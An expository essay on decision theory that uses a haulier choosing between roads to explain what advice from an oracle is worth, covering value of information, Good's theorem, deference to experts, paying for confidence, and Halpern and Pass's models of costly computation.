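# Paying to learn the best decision, and the value of computing decisions in advance

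## The puzzle of paying for an answer one could work out

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose among acts when it is unsure what each will bring about. In the standard version, which *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) traces back to the statistician Leonard Savage, the agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a utility to each possible outcome, which is a number reflecting how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the agent counts each pound as one unit of utility, a ticket that pays £10 when a fair coin lands heads and nothing when it lands tails has an expected utility of 5. The agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility.

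An agent can often buy information or advice before it chooses, and it can estimate the value of this help by comparing the expected utility of choosing with and without it. The value of advice is puzzling when the advice is only the answer to a problem the agent already has the means to solve.

### The haulier and the oracle

For example, a haulier with a lorry full of cut flowers can take either of two roads to the market. The road over the mountain pass is short, and if the pass is open she earns £1,000. If it is closed she has to turn back, the flowers spoil and she earns nothing. The coast road is slow but always open, and the late delivery earns her £700. Each extra pound matters to her as much as the last, so pounds can stand in for utility.

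She can also work out which road to take. For years she has kept a logbook of the weather and the state of the pass. She can look up the mornings that resembled this one, count how often the pass was open, and use that frequency to calculate the expected utility of taking it. If she does, she will find an 80% chance that the pass is open. That gives the pass an expected utility of 800, compared with 700 for the coast road, so she should take the pass.

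Before she opens the logbook, a man at the depot offers to tell her the best road for £50. He is an oracle, which here means a source that names the best act or procedure for a price. She knows that his answers are reliable. Should she pay him?

There is a short argument for keeping the money:

1. She has a method that finds the best road.
2. Nobody should pay for what she already has.
3. So she should not pay the oracle.

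People don't act in line with this argument. Companies pay to learn about a manufacturing process that will speed up production, as Halpern and colleagues point out, and people buy books on speed-reading, although they could read the same pages slowly for free. This doesn't show that they are right to pay. But "the best road" and "has a method" can each mean several things, and the argument's conclusion follows on only some of those readings.

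### What the oracle might be naming

Suppose the man has just driven down from the pass and knows whether the barrier is up. He can then use "the best road" to mean the one that will in fact earn her the most. If snow has closed the pass, he will say "the coast", although she would have chosen the mountain road from her logbook. *Decision Theory FAQ*, an online introduction to the field, calls a decision right if its actual outcome is at least as good as every other possible outcome, and rational if the agent does what she has most reason to do at the time. Her logbook can give her a rational decision, but she can be certain of the right one only by buying the man's answer.

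The two can differ greatly. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010), a paper on how to compare ways of deciding, uses the example of a lottery. Someone wins every week, but the winner's decision to buy a ticket was still irrational, and a person who turned down the same ticket decided rationally. An oracle that could pick out the winning ticket would be worth nearly the whole jackpot. An oracle that only reported the best choice given the odds would tell everyone not to buy a ticket, and people who already knew the odds would pay nothing for it.

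In another version of the story, the man has not been near the pass. He has read her logbook and looked at the same thermometer, and he calculates quickly. By "the best road" he now means the act with the highest expected utility on her present evidence. He will say "the pass", and that will be the correct answer to his question even on a morning when snow has closed the pass.

Textbooks usually pose this question. *Planning with Uncertainty*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, assumes that agents know which actions they can carry out, that a probability distribution over outcomes describes the effect of each action, and that utilities express the agents' preferences. Under these assumptions, an agent that acts for only one step should take the action with the highest expected utility. This is a point decision, a choice of one act at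 one moment given what the agent knows then, such as the haulier's choice of road this morning.

Most real advisers fall between the man who has seen the barrier and the man who has only read the logbook. A forecaster with a better barometer cannot be sure about the pass either, but he knows something the haulier doesn't, and his recommendation conveys some of it. It is easier to judge what an answer is worth to her after asking how much of it depends on facts she lacks and how much follows from facts she already has.

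The man could also offer her a rule for the whole winter instead of an answer for this morning. A decision procedure is a rule that assigns an act to every situation the agent might face, such as "take the pass after frost and the coast after snow". To compare procedures, he needs a problem class to average over, which is a set of decision problems with a weight on each. Hers might be the mornings of one winter, three quarters of them frosty, like today, and the rest snowy. Suppose the pass is open on 80% of the frosty mornings and 30% of the snowy ones.

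With these figures, "pass after frost, coast after snow" earns her £775 a morning on average, "always the coast" earns £700 and "always the pass" earns £675. Today is frosty, so under the best of these rules she takes the pass, which is also the best act on her evidence. One would expect this agreement in ordinary cases. If a rule can depend on everything she knows each morning, and it affects her earnings only through the road she takes, then following the rule with the best average means taking the best act each morning.

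The best procedure doesn't always lead to the best act, though. Suppose her drivers can't be trusted to tell frost from snow, so she must give them one road for the whole winter. The best available procedure is then "always the coast", even though the coast road is worth £100 less than the pass on a frosty morning. That gives her no reason to call the procedure a mistake, since always taking the pass would do worse over the winter. But someone who paid to learn the best procedure would be wrong to assume that it also gives the best act today.

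The opposite misreading is to think a procedure is good because it gave one good result. Yudkowsky describes an agent, Abby, who takes the alphabetically first option whenever she has exactly four to choose from. Offered a 50% chance of $1,000, a 90% chance of $10,000, a 10% chance of $10 and an 8% chance of $100, she takes the last of these, because "eight" comes before "fifty", "ninety" and "ten". On average, she gets about $9,000 less than she would from the best option. If the lotteries were renamed so that the 90% chance of $10,000 came first alphabetically, the same rule would select it. Her choice would then be the best one available given the evidence, but her procedure would be as bad as before.

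*What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, makes a related distinction between three theories. The first is a theory of the best action. The second is a theory of the best policy (a decision procedure, in the terms used here) where the environment may read the policy directly. The third is a theory of the best agent to build, which has to take limits on computation into account. This third theory is also relevant to the haulier, because her logbook is only useful to her if she can work through it.

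### What it means to say that she can calculate

In one sense, the haulier can calculate the best road if her evidence determines which road is best and some method would derive the answer from it, however long that took. This ability in principle is easy to have. For example, anyone who knows the definition of π can in principle calculate its trillionth digit.

Savage saw that this was awkward for his theory. A person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would need to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize, because the postulates require her to act on everything that follows logically from what she knows. The philosopher Ian Hacking calls the problem entirely general, and that seems correct. The haulier's 80% follows from her logbook and her thermometer much as the digit follows from the definition of π, so on the strict theory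 she should already be acting on it before she consults the logbook.

In a more everyday sense, she can calculate the answer at a cost. The logbook might take her an hour, in which she could have earned £60 loading another lorry. She has a method but doesn't already have the answer, so the second premise of the argument against paying doesn't apply to her.

She may also not have time to calculate. If the lorry has to leave in ten minutes, a method that takes an hour is no use to her this morning, however little it costs.

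Halpern and colleagues illustrate the difference with a numerical example. An agent is given a number below 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) and must either say whether it is prime or pass. A correct answer scores 10 and passing scores 1, but the agent loses 10 if its program runs for more than 2²⁰ steps (about a million). A correct answer that comes late therefore scores 0, which is worse than passing. Suppose the agent uses the method taught at school and tries dividing the number by every smaller number up to its square root. For the largest primes in the range, that takes about a million divisions of several steps each, so the program overruns. Although the agent could in principle settle the question for every number in the range, it should still pass on a large prime.

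They also notice that once the agent has the number, the best possible program does no arithmetic. It just prints the correct answer and stops. The only two candidates are a program that prints "prime" and one that prints "not prime". The agent could run either with almost no computation, but it doesn't know which is best. Similarly, the haulier can drive either road but doesn't know which to take. The oracle sells the knowledge of which act to pick, and the value of that knowledge depends on what keeps the buyer from getting it without the oracle.

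### What an ideal reasoner would pay

To separate the price of facts from the price of calculation, it helps to imagine an ideal reasoner that draws every consequence of its information instantly and at no cost. Shown a number of any length, it knows immediately whether the number is prime. Savage's postulates describe such an agent, although no person or machine is like this. Before the lorry leaves, the agent can calculate, at no cost, everything that it can calculate in principle.

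The short argument against paying is sound if the haulier is an ideal reasoner and the man offers to tell her which act is best on her present evidence. She already knows he will say "the pass", so hearing it changes none of her probabilities, and she drives the road she would have driven anyway. Paying £50 leaves her with an expected £750 instead of £800, and any smaller fee would also be wasted.

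To model an agent that is unsure whether a number is prime, Halpern and colleagues have to include states of the world in which the number counts as prime although it isn't. An ideal reasoner gives such states zero probability, so it has no doubt about the arithmetic that an oracle could resolve.

The same goes for the name of the best procedure if she knows the problem class. She can compare every possible rule for the winter without effort, so she learns nothing from the man's recommendation. If she doesn't know how often it snows and he does, she can learn something about that from his recommendation, and she may reasonably pay for it.

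The man who has seen the barrier is different, because she cannot work out from the logbook whether the pass is open this morning, and so cannot predict his answer. She thinks there is an 80% chance he will say "the pass" and a 20% chance he will say "the coast". If he says "the coast", she avoids a wasted journey and earns £700 instead of nothing. His answer is therefore worth £140 a morning on average, so £50 is a good price. The first premise of the argument fails here, because her method could never find the road that is actually best.

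If an agent has to pay for its calculations, it can be worth paying to learn which act is best on its own evidence. The fee must be less than both the cost of working out the answer and the loss the agent would expect from choosing without it. Even an ideal reasoner can have a reason to pay to settle a decision early if someone else will act on a prediction of its choice before it chooses. On Yudkowsky's account, however, paying brings no reliable gain unless agents who decide on the same act at different times end up with different outcomes.

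## What it is worth to learn which act is best

Hearing from the man who had seen the barrier was worth up to £140 to the haulier, and the value of any other missing fact can be worked out the same way. The value of information is the rise in expected utility from learning something before choosing, so it is also the most one should pay to learn it.

In a smaller example, act A pays £100 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, while act B pays £60 in both. The states are equally likely, and each extra pound again matters as much as the last. If the agent chooses now, A has an expected utility of 50 and B has 60, so it takes B. If it could learn the state first, it would take A in state 1 for 100 and B in state 2 for 60, an average of 80. Learning the state is therefore worth 80 − 60 = 20.

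### Perfect information

Perfect information is knowledge of the state itself. To find its value, the agent averages the best payoff available in each state, and subtracts the expected utility of the best act it could choose now. If P(s) is the probability of state s, and u(a, s) is the utility of act a in that state, the value of perfect information is

Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

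The two terms contain the same probabilities and utilities, but in the first the agent picks an act separately for each state, while in the second it has to pick one act for all states.

The difference is also the average amount by which the act chosen now falls short of the best one. B falls short by £40 in state 1 and by nothing in state 2, so its average shortfall is £20. The haulier's mountain road falls short by £700 on the 20% of mornings when the pass is closed, so its average shortfall is £140, as before.

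An agent that is nearly sure of the state has little to gain from learning it. If state 1 had a probability of 90%, the agent would take A, which falls £60 short in state 2, and perfect information would be worth only £6. The value of perfect information peaks at £24, when state 1 has a probability of 60% and the agent is indifferent between the acts. No forecaster can be worth more than perfect information, so the agent can quickly reject any who charges more than perfect information would be worth.

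The subtraction gives a price in pounds only because utility is linear in money. If it weren't, the agent would have to subtract the fee from every payoff and find the fee at which buying and not buying are equally good. For example, if its utility were the square root of its money, it would pay about £18.30 for perfect information instead of £20.

### Why the name of the best act is enough

An oracle that only names the best act is worth as much as one that reveals the state. Let b(s) be the act with the highest utility in state s. If the oracle names b(s) and the agent takes it, the agent's expected utility is Σₛ P(s) · u(b(s), s), which is the first term of the formula above. Knowing the state as well would add nothing, because the agent would only use it to find b(s).

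In the A/B example, learning which act is best also reveals the state, but usually it doesn't. Snow, a rockfall or a broken-down lorry could each close the pass, and the man at the depot would say "the coast" in all three cases. The haulier wouldn't learn which had happened, but she would take the same road whichever it was.

The equality holds for one decision at a time. If she also has to plan tomorrow's trip, she would like to know whether the obstacle is snow, which may last all week, or a lorry that someone will tow away tonight. The man also needs to know more about her if he is to name the best road than if he only describes the pass. If he thinks a late delivery earns her nothing, he may send her up an open but dangerous road when she would have settled for £700.

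### Why free information never lowers expected utility

Most sources of information, such as a barometer, shift the haulier's probabilities without revealing the state, so they could mislead her. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information of any quality still cannot lower expected utility, given some assumptions about the agent and the observation.

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the problem Good was trying to solve. Ten years before Good, the philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. He was criticising the view that probability is a logical relation between a claim and the evidence for it. On that view, a racehorse called Eclipse can have one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it and another given everything known about the race, and both are correct.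 Anyone betting on Eclipse would rather use the second, but Ayer thought the view could not explain why.

Good's explanation was that the bettor expects to do better by using it. Suppose an agent has to choose among acts Aⱼ without knowing which of several hypotheses Hᵢ is true. Its utility from act Aⱼ when Hᵢ is true is uᵢⱼ. Before choosing, it can make a free observation with possible results Eₖ, exactly one of which will occur. The proof then runs as follows:

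1. If the agent chooses now, its expected utility is maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.
2. If it observes Eₖ first, it replaces each P(Hᵢ) with P(Hᵢ | Eₖ), the probability of the hypothesis given the result, and takes the act that is then best. Averaged over the possible results, its expected utility is Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ.
3. By Bayes's theorem, P(Eₖ) P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) = P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ). Let f(j, k) stand for Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ, which is the part of act j's expected utility that comes from cases where result k occurs. The expected utility of observing first is then Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k).
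4. Since one of the results must occur, adding f(j, k) over all the results gives the whole expected utility of act j. The expected utility of choosing now is therefore maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).
5. Whichever act is best to choose now, the agent can still take it after any result. The best act after each result must do at least as well, so Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) is at least as large as maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The gain is zero if some single act is among the best after every possible result. Otherwise it is positive.

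In the A/B example, an oracle that is right 80% of the time in either state will name A with probability 50%. When it names A, the state is 1 with probability 80%. The table gives f for each act and answer.

| | Oracle names A | Oracle names B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Agent takes B | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Agent takes the better act | 40 | 30 | 70 |

Without the oracle, the agent has to pick one row for both columns, so it gets 60. The oracle lets it pick the larger number in each column and get 70, so the answer is worth 10.

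Ayer had asked about evidence the agent already has, whereas the proof is about making a new observation. Good replied that existing evidence is like a record, and that consulting a record is itself an observation. The haulier's logbook is such a record, so if opening it and working through it were free, the theorem would imply that she should do so. Graves (1989) points out that Good treats evidence an agent could acquire later as if the agent already had it, and restates the argument with the passage of time made explicit. The timing matters because an agent deciding whether to gather evidence has to predict how it will use that evidence.

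The theorem also concerns the agent's own expectations. Even a good oracle will sometimes name A in state 2, and the agent will then get nothing when it would otherwise have had £60. As Torsell shows, Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw, had distinguished two versions of the claim in 1931. If someone making a long series of bets has probabilities that match the actual frequencies of the events, more evidence will in fact bring them at least as much money. Without that assumption, she could show only that the bettor should expect at least as much. Good's theorem is the weaker version, so an agent with badly mistaken probabilities may do worse after learning something true.

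### What the proof assumes

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, draws out several assumptions that Good's proof relies on without stating them. Together with the ones in Good's own set-up, they are:

1. The observation costs nothing. If it has a price, the agent must compare the price with the gain.
2. The agent assigns the same probabilities to the states whichever act it is considering. This holds in Savage's decision theory. The theorem fails in the rival theory of Richard Jeffrey, where choosing an act can be evidence about the state.
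3. Making the observation doesn't change the state in any way that matters. Skyrms's counterexample is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and lights it to make sure.
4. The agent can still choose from the same acts afterwards, and they still have the same consequences.
5. The agent can describe every possible result in advance, and knows that exactly one of them will occur.
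6. The agent is certain that it will respond to the result by conditionalising, which means replacing each of its probabilities with the probability given that result.
7. The agent is certain that it will then take the act that is best on its new probabilities.

The last two assumptions are about what the agent believes it will do. An agent that reasons well could still have grounds to refuse free information if it expected someone to tamper with its reasoning before it could respond.

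Skyrms shows that assumptions 5 and 6 are stronger than necessary. People often change their minds without being able to state exactly what they observed, such as when a glance at the sky makes the haulier more confident of snow. She only needs to trust the change in advance. If she supposes that she will be 70% confident of snow after looking up, she should consider snow 70% likely on that supposition, and likewise for any other probability she might end up with. Ulysses did not trust the sirens' song in this way. He expected it to stop him believing that the rocks were dangerous, but he didn't think the rocks would be any safer if that happened.

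### Oracles that make mistakes

An oracle that is right more than half the time can still be worth nothing, because its answer may never change what the agent does. In the A/B example, the agent should take A only if state 1 is more than 60% likely. If the oracle is right with probability r in either state, the probability of state 1 is r after it names A and 1 − r after it names B. When r is between 40% and 60%, neither probability exceeds 60%, so the agent takes B whichever act the oracle names.

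If the oracle is right more than 60% of the time, its answer is worth 50r − 30 pounds, where r is the probability that it is right. The answer is worth £5 at 70%, £10 at 80% and £20 at 100%. An oracle that is right less than 40% of the time is also useful if the agent knows how unreliable it is, because the agent can do the opposite of what it recommends. An oracle that is always wrong is therefore worth the full £20.

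An oracle can therefore be better than a coin toss and still be worth nothing. Plotted against the probability of state 1, the expected utility of the best act stays flat at 60 until the probability reaches 60%, then rises to 100. An 80% oracle moves the agent's probability from 50% to either 80% or 20%. The best act is worth 80 at the higher probability and 60 at the lower one, an average of 70. A 55% oracle moves the probability only to 55% or 45%, both on the flat part of the line, where the best act is still worth 60.

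The flat part exists because the agent has only two acts to choose from. In a two-page note from the 1920s, which Skyrms reproduces in part, Frank Ramsey considered an agent that can adjust its act by small amounts. The haulier could do this if she were deciding how many flowers to load. If the best amount depends on the probability of the state, the line curves everywhere, and any free observation that bears on the state has some value.

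An oracle's value also depends on which mistakes it makes. Taking A instead of B in state 2 costs the agent £60, while taking B instead of A in state 1 costs £40. An oracle that is right 80% of the time is worth £8 if its only mistake is naming A in state 2. It is worth £12 if its only mistake is naming B in state 1. The oracle in the table, which is also right 80% of the time, makes both mistakes equally often and is worth £10.

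An oracle that stays silent when it doesn't know the state is worth more than one that guesses. Suppose an oracle knows the state half the time and otherwise stays silent. The agent gains the full £20 half the time, so the oracle is worth £10. If the oracle tossed a coin whenever it didn't know, it would be right 75% of the time, but its answers would be worth only £7.50 because the agent couldn't tell which were guesses.

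Young and Belmonte (2020), in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, study an oracle that may stay silent. One player in a two-player game can pay it to reveal the opponent's move, and a larger payment makes a reply more likely. In their first example, the buyer wins 1 if both players choose their first option, 2 if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. The opponent loses whatever the buyer wins.

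When nobody can buy information, the opponent's equilibrium strategy is to choose the first option two-thirds of the time. The buyer then wins 2/3 on average with either option, but would average 4/3 if the oracle always replied. A guaranteed reply is therefore worth 2/3, so the buyer should start paying only if the probability of a reply rises by at least 1.5 per unit of money, the threshold that Young and Belmonte derive. If the opponent always made the same move, the buyer would already know the best response, and a reply would be worth nothing.

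### Letting another's judgement decide

An agent can ignore advice, but it loses this protection if it hands over the decision. In the A/B example, an agent that always obeys an oracle of reliability r has an expected utility of 30 + 50r. At 80% reliability this is 70, the same as it would get by listening and then choosing for itself. At 55% it is 57.5, which is worse than taking B without asking. If the oracle is always wrong, an agent that obeys it gets 30, while an agent that listens and does the opposite gets 80.

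Human advisers rarely have a known error rate, and they hold opinions about many things with different degrees of confidence. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) ask when an agent should want to base its decisions on an expert's probabilities instead of its own, which they compare to giving the expert power of attorney. The agent should be willing to do this if, for every decision it might face, it expects the act that is best according to the expert's probabilities to do at least as well as any act it could pick without consulting her.

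An agent can sensibly hand over its decisions to an expert even if it would not adopt the expert's probabilities exactly on learning them. For example, the best-informed person in a room may not be sure that she is the best informed. If the agent learns that she is, it becomes certain of something she still doubts, so it can't match all her probabilities, but it could still sensibly prefer her judgement to its own.

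Dorst and colleagues propose a weaker condition called total trust. Whenever the agent learns that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least t, its own estimate of that quantity should also be at least t:

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

This has to hold for every quantity X and every threshold t. It also implies that when the agent learns that her estimate is at most t, its own estimate should be at most t. The two estimates don't have to be equal.

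They prove that an agent totally trusts an expert if and only if it would let her make any decision on its behalf. One half of the proof is simple. If total trust fails, the agent might, for example, value a gamble at only £45 when it learns that the expert values it at £50 or more. The agent would then not let her choose between the gamble and a certain sum just below £50, close enough to £50 that her estimate can never fall between the two. She would take the gamble whenever she values it at £50 or more, and in those cases the agent expects to get £45 instead of nearly £50, so it would do better to take the certain sum itself.

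Two of their examples show what total trust allows and what it rules out. In the first, an agent thinks that possibilities a and b are equally likely, and knows that an expert will be 90% confident of a if a is true and 80% confident of b if b is true. The agent can't be sure which she will favour, but either way she will be closer to the truth than the agent is, so the agent should let her decide. In the second, a supposed expert always gives 80% to whichever possibility is false. If she has to bet one unit on a or b at even odds, she is certain to lose it, while the agent would break even on average by betting for itself.

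An agent can trust an expert about every yes-or-no question and still have reason not to let the expert decide for it. Dorst and colleagues describe an agent that gives three possibilities probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. Whenever it learns that the expert's confidence in a claim is at least a certain level, its own confidence becomes at least that high. But an option that pays 29, −3 or −13 in the three cases has an expected value of −0.26 for the agent, while the expert would give it a positive expected value in every case and accept it. Decisions depend on amounts as well as on which claims are true, so the agent also needs to trust the expert's estimates of amounts, which total trust covers.

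Trust can also be limited to one subject. Many people would let a weather forecaster decide whether they take an umbrella, but not whether they throw out old bananas. An adviser can deserve total trust on a single question even if she is sometimes overconfident, as *local trust*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, illustrates with an adviser called Alice.

The A/B example shows how this can happen. Suppose an adviser gives state 1 a probability of 95%, 65% or 10%, each a third of the time, and state 1 actually occurs 95%, 55% and 0% of the time, respectively. When she says 65%, she is overconfident and takes A, although B would do better on average. But when she gives a probability of 65% or more, state 1 occurs 75% of the time, so the condition for total trust still holds. Letting her decide yields an average of £70, compared with £60 for an agent that decides alone. An agent that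 could hear her probability and correct for her overconfidence would average about £71.67.

### Paying for answers that change nothing

If the same act is best whatever the answer is, the answer does not meet Good's condition for a gain and is worth nothing. People will still pay for such answers.

*Paying for confidence* (Eliaz and Schotter, 2010) summarises a well-known case that Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir reported in 1992. The experimenters offered students a large discount on a holiday if they paid before an important exam. Most preferred to give up the discount and wait for their results, but once they knew the results, most said they would have gone whether they had passed or failed. In a related experiment, participants played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect. Most asked to wait until they knew the other player's move, even though most defected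 whichever move it was.

Tversky and Shafir called this the disjunction effect. They thought that people fail to work out what they would do given each possible answer. Eliaz and Schotter suggest another reading of the holiday study. Students go on holiday as a reward if they pass and as a consolation if they fail. Because the reasons differ, students may wrongly expect their choices to differ too, and so think that the exam result will be useful.

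Eliaz and Schotter designed an experiment to remove this ambiguity. They recruited 97 undergraduates at New York University and asked each to guess which of two boxes, A or B, contained $20. A computer picked one of two urns with equal probability and drew a ball from it, marked A or B, to decide where the money went. The participants knew what was in each urn. Both urns always held more A balls than B balls, so box A was the better choice whichever urn the computer had picked.

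Each participant had $4 to spend, and could pay a fee to learn which urn it was. They considered a series of situations with different urns and fees of $0.50, $2 or $4, and the experimenters then picked one at random and played it out. In one of the situations, all the balls in one urn and 60% of those in the other were marked A. Choosing box A gave an 80% chance of winning, or $16 on average, with or without the information. Paying $0.50 to learn the urn reduced this average to $15.50.

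Eliaz and Schotter varied what the participants did before they received the offer:

| Before the offer | Paid $0.50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 of 23 (78%) |
| Said which box they would choose for each urn | 11 of 21 (52%) |
| Made their final choice of box | 1 of 21 (5%) |

About half of the participants who had first said which box they would choose for each urn still paid. They had just worked through both possibilities, so the disjunction effect can't be the whole explanation. Nor can a wish to avoid the effort of thinking. It takes no thought to choose box A when every ball is marked A, but these participants had already done the thinking. Both explanations may still play a part, since fewer people paid than in the first group, but with groups this small the drop could also be due to chance.

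Curiosity is another possible explanation. *The Demand for and Avoidance of Information* describes curiosity as a desire to fill gaps in one's knowledge, and cites this experiment as evidence that people will pay to satisfy it. But only one of the participants who had already chosen a box paid, though they knew no more about the urn than the others did. A defender of this explanation could reply that people lose interest in the question once they have chosen.

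Eliaz and Schotter think people like to feel confident at the moment they choose. In their model, a person who expects to win with probability θ gets utility θ from the prospect of the prize, plus v(θ) from confidence. They assume v rises faster as θ approaches 1. If v(θ) = θ², for example, choosing at 80% confidence gives 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44. If the person learns the urn first, they choose at either 100% or 60% confidence, which gives an average of 0.8 + 0.68 = 1.48. So they will pay a little for the information, even though it can't change their choice or their chance of winning.

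The model also predicts that people will care more about ruling out the worst case than about confirming the best one. Eliaz and Schotter tested this with three equally likely states. Box A was the better choice in all three, but by different margins. Participants could pay to learn whether a particular state was the true one, and most of those who paid asked about the state in which box A was least likely to contain the money. Eliaz and Schotter report that their findings held up in another group, where participants faced the same decision repeatedly.

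Good's theorem is compatible with valuing confidence, because it doesn't restrict what an agent values. If a buyer values feeling sure, the answer changes an outcome they care about, so its value should include that feeling as well as any effect on the $20. A buyer who pays only because they haven't considered what they would do after each answer is making a mistake, which they can avoid by considering this before they pay.

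## What an answer is worth when calculation has a cost

The formula for the value of information gives every mathematical answer a value of zero. The states in the formula are ways the world might be, and a mathematical truth holds in all of them. For example, 1,000,003 is prime in every state, so an agent that learns this can't rule out any state, and the two terms of the formula are equal.

That is the right result for an ideal reasoner. For anyone who would need an hour with pencil and paper, it seems plainly wrong.

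### Savage's question and Hacking's reply

Savage raised the difficulty himself in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), using the example of a bet on a remote digit of π. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether the attempt would end in paradox. The worry is understandable, since weighing the cost of thinking also takes thought.

In the same year, Hacking proposed replacing what is logically possible with what is possible as far as the person knows. A person may then give some probability to a false mathematical claim if she hasn't found out that it is false. A proof can therefore change her probabilities, so a mathematical answer can have value to her. To measure that value, the theory must also include the cost of calculating the answer herself.

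*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) describes a game that shows why the effort of calculating matters. A player sees a random odd number and can say whether it is prime, winning $2 if right and losing $1,000 if wrong, or give up and take $1. If calculating took no effort, the player should work out the answer however long the number is. Most people would give up on a long number, because the extra $1 for a right answer isn't worth the effort.

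### Choosing an algorithm instead of an act

In Halpern and Pass (2011), *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, the agent's decision already includes the cost of computing. The model works as follows:

1. The agent has some initial information t, such as the number it must test.
2. It chooses an algorithm M, which takes t as its input and outputs an act. Formally, M is a Turing machine, an idealised computer program.
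3. Running M has a complexity, which is a number that can stand for time, memory, the size of the program, or even how hard the program is to think of.
4. The agent's utility depends on the state, its information, the act and the complexity. In the simplest case, it is the payoff minus the cost of the computation.
5. The agent may be unsure what M will output, how long it will run and whether its output is correct. Each state s settles all of these.
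6. The agent chooses the algorithm with the highest expected utility.

If O(M, s, t) is the output of M in state s and C(M, s, t) is its complexity, the expected utility of M is

Σₛ,ₜ P(s, t) · u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t))

Because of the fifth step, the model includes states in which a number that isn't prime counts as prime. Philosophers call these impossible possible worlds. A program's running time on a given input is also a mathematical fact, so states in which it has a different running time are impossible too.

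Halpern and Pass's main example is a bet on whether a number is prime. A correct answer wins $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. If the agent thinks the number is equally likely to be prime or composite, and a reliable test costs $300, then guessing has an expected utility of 0, passing has 1, and testing has 700, so the agent should test. If the test cost $1,200, the agent should pass.

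By the same accounting, ignoring evidence can be sensible. Good's theorem covers free observations, but reading and interpreting a report takes effort. Suppose an agent earns 1 for guessing a hidden bit correctly, each signal about the bit is right 80% of the time, and the agent loses 0.03 for each signal it reads. If it fixes the number of signals in advance, it averages 0.77 by reading one, 0.806 by reading three and 0.792 by reading five, so it should read three and ignore the rest.

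Halpern and Pass use this kind of reasoning to explain why people give more weight to evidence they hear early. It could also explain why two people given the same evidence can end up disagreeing more than they did before. One of them may start closer to a conclusion, find that considering more evidence isn't worth the effort, and stop before reaching the evidence that points the other way.

Halpern and Pass offer a similar explanation of the preference for what one already has. At Harvard, older professors already enrolled in a health plan switched to new options much less often than newly arrived professors chose them. Someone with a tolerable plan may reasonably decide that comparing the others isn't worth the trouble. This shows that the behaviour could be rational, but other causes would produce the same pattern. The preference is also sometimes stronger when there are more alternatives.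 To explain this, they must also assume that the cost of starting a comparison rises with the number of alternatives.

### The combination of the safe

In one of their examples, a safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000. The agent considers each number equally likely, and learning the right one is worth $1,000,000 to it. The safe's combination is a string of 40 binary digits. If someone offers to tell the agent the first 20 digits, how much are they worth?

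Learning the digits leaves each of the thousand numbers with a 0.001 probability of being the secret, so an agent that considers only its beliefs about the secret would value the digits at zero. But the digits reduce the maximum number of combinations it has to try from 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, to 2²⁰, about a million.

Halpern and Pass give the agent time for 2²⁰ attempts. Without the digits, it can try only about one in a million of the possible combinations, so its expected gain is $1,000,000 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 95 cents. With the digits, it is certain to open the safe, so they are worth almost the full $1,000,000.

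Most of that value comes from the last few digits. Each digit the agent learns doubles its chance of opening the safe in time, so ten digits give it an expected gain of about $977 and nineteen give it $500,000. The twentieth digit adds as much as the first nineteen together. A buyer who was offered the digits one at a time, and considered only the next digit, would pay almost nothing for the early ones.

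An ideal reasoner would need no help with the primality bet, because the number itself determines whether it is prime. But nothing the agent knows determines the safe's combination, so even an ideal reasoner would have to try combinations. It would pay to learn the digits unless attempts took no time. The safe therefore shows that information can be valuable because it shortens a search. It doesn't show that mathematical answers are valuable, which the primality bet illustrates better.

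### The value of computational information

The value of computational information is the value of learning something that makes a calculation cheaper or feasible. Halpern and Pass define it by putting algorithms in place of acts in the ordinary formula. Suppose the agent will learn which of several groups of states, q, contains the true one. The value of learning this is

E[ sup_M E(u_M | q) ] − sup_M E(u_M)

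Here u_M is the utility of running M, including its cost. "Sup" means the least upper bound, used instead of the maximum because there may be infinitely many algorithms and no single best one. As in Good's proof, the value can't be negative, because the agent can still run the algorithm it would have picked anyway.

An agent can learn that a certain program is reliable, or which of many programs is reliable. Halpern and Pass return to the version of the primality problem in which a correct answer scores 10, passing scores 1 and the agent has about a million steps. Suppose the agent knows that some fast program always gives the right answer, but not which one. Learning which one guarantees it a score of 10.

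If the number is drawn at random from those below 2⁴⁰, this knowledge is worth little, because fewer than 4% of those numbers are prime and a program that always prints "not prime" already averages close to 10. If primes and composites are equally likely, Halpern and Pass put the value close to 9, since the agent can do little better than pass. That figure depends on a penalty for wrong answers, which their example omits. If a wrong answer scored 0, the agent could average 5 by guessing, so the program would be worth at most 5.

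Information can also take too much computation to use. Halpern and Pass consider an agent that earns 100 for guessing a number between 1 and 100. An informant who will answer seven yes-or-no questions is worth 99, because the agent can halve the range with each question until one number is left. A second informant sends the product of two large primes and reveals the number only if the agent can factor it. The best possible conversation with this informant would still bring the agent 100. But if factoring is as hard as most people believe, the agent shouldn't attempt it, and the conversation is worth nothing or close to it.

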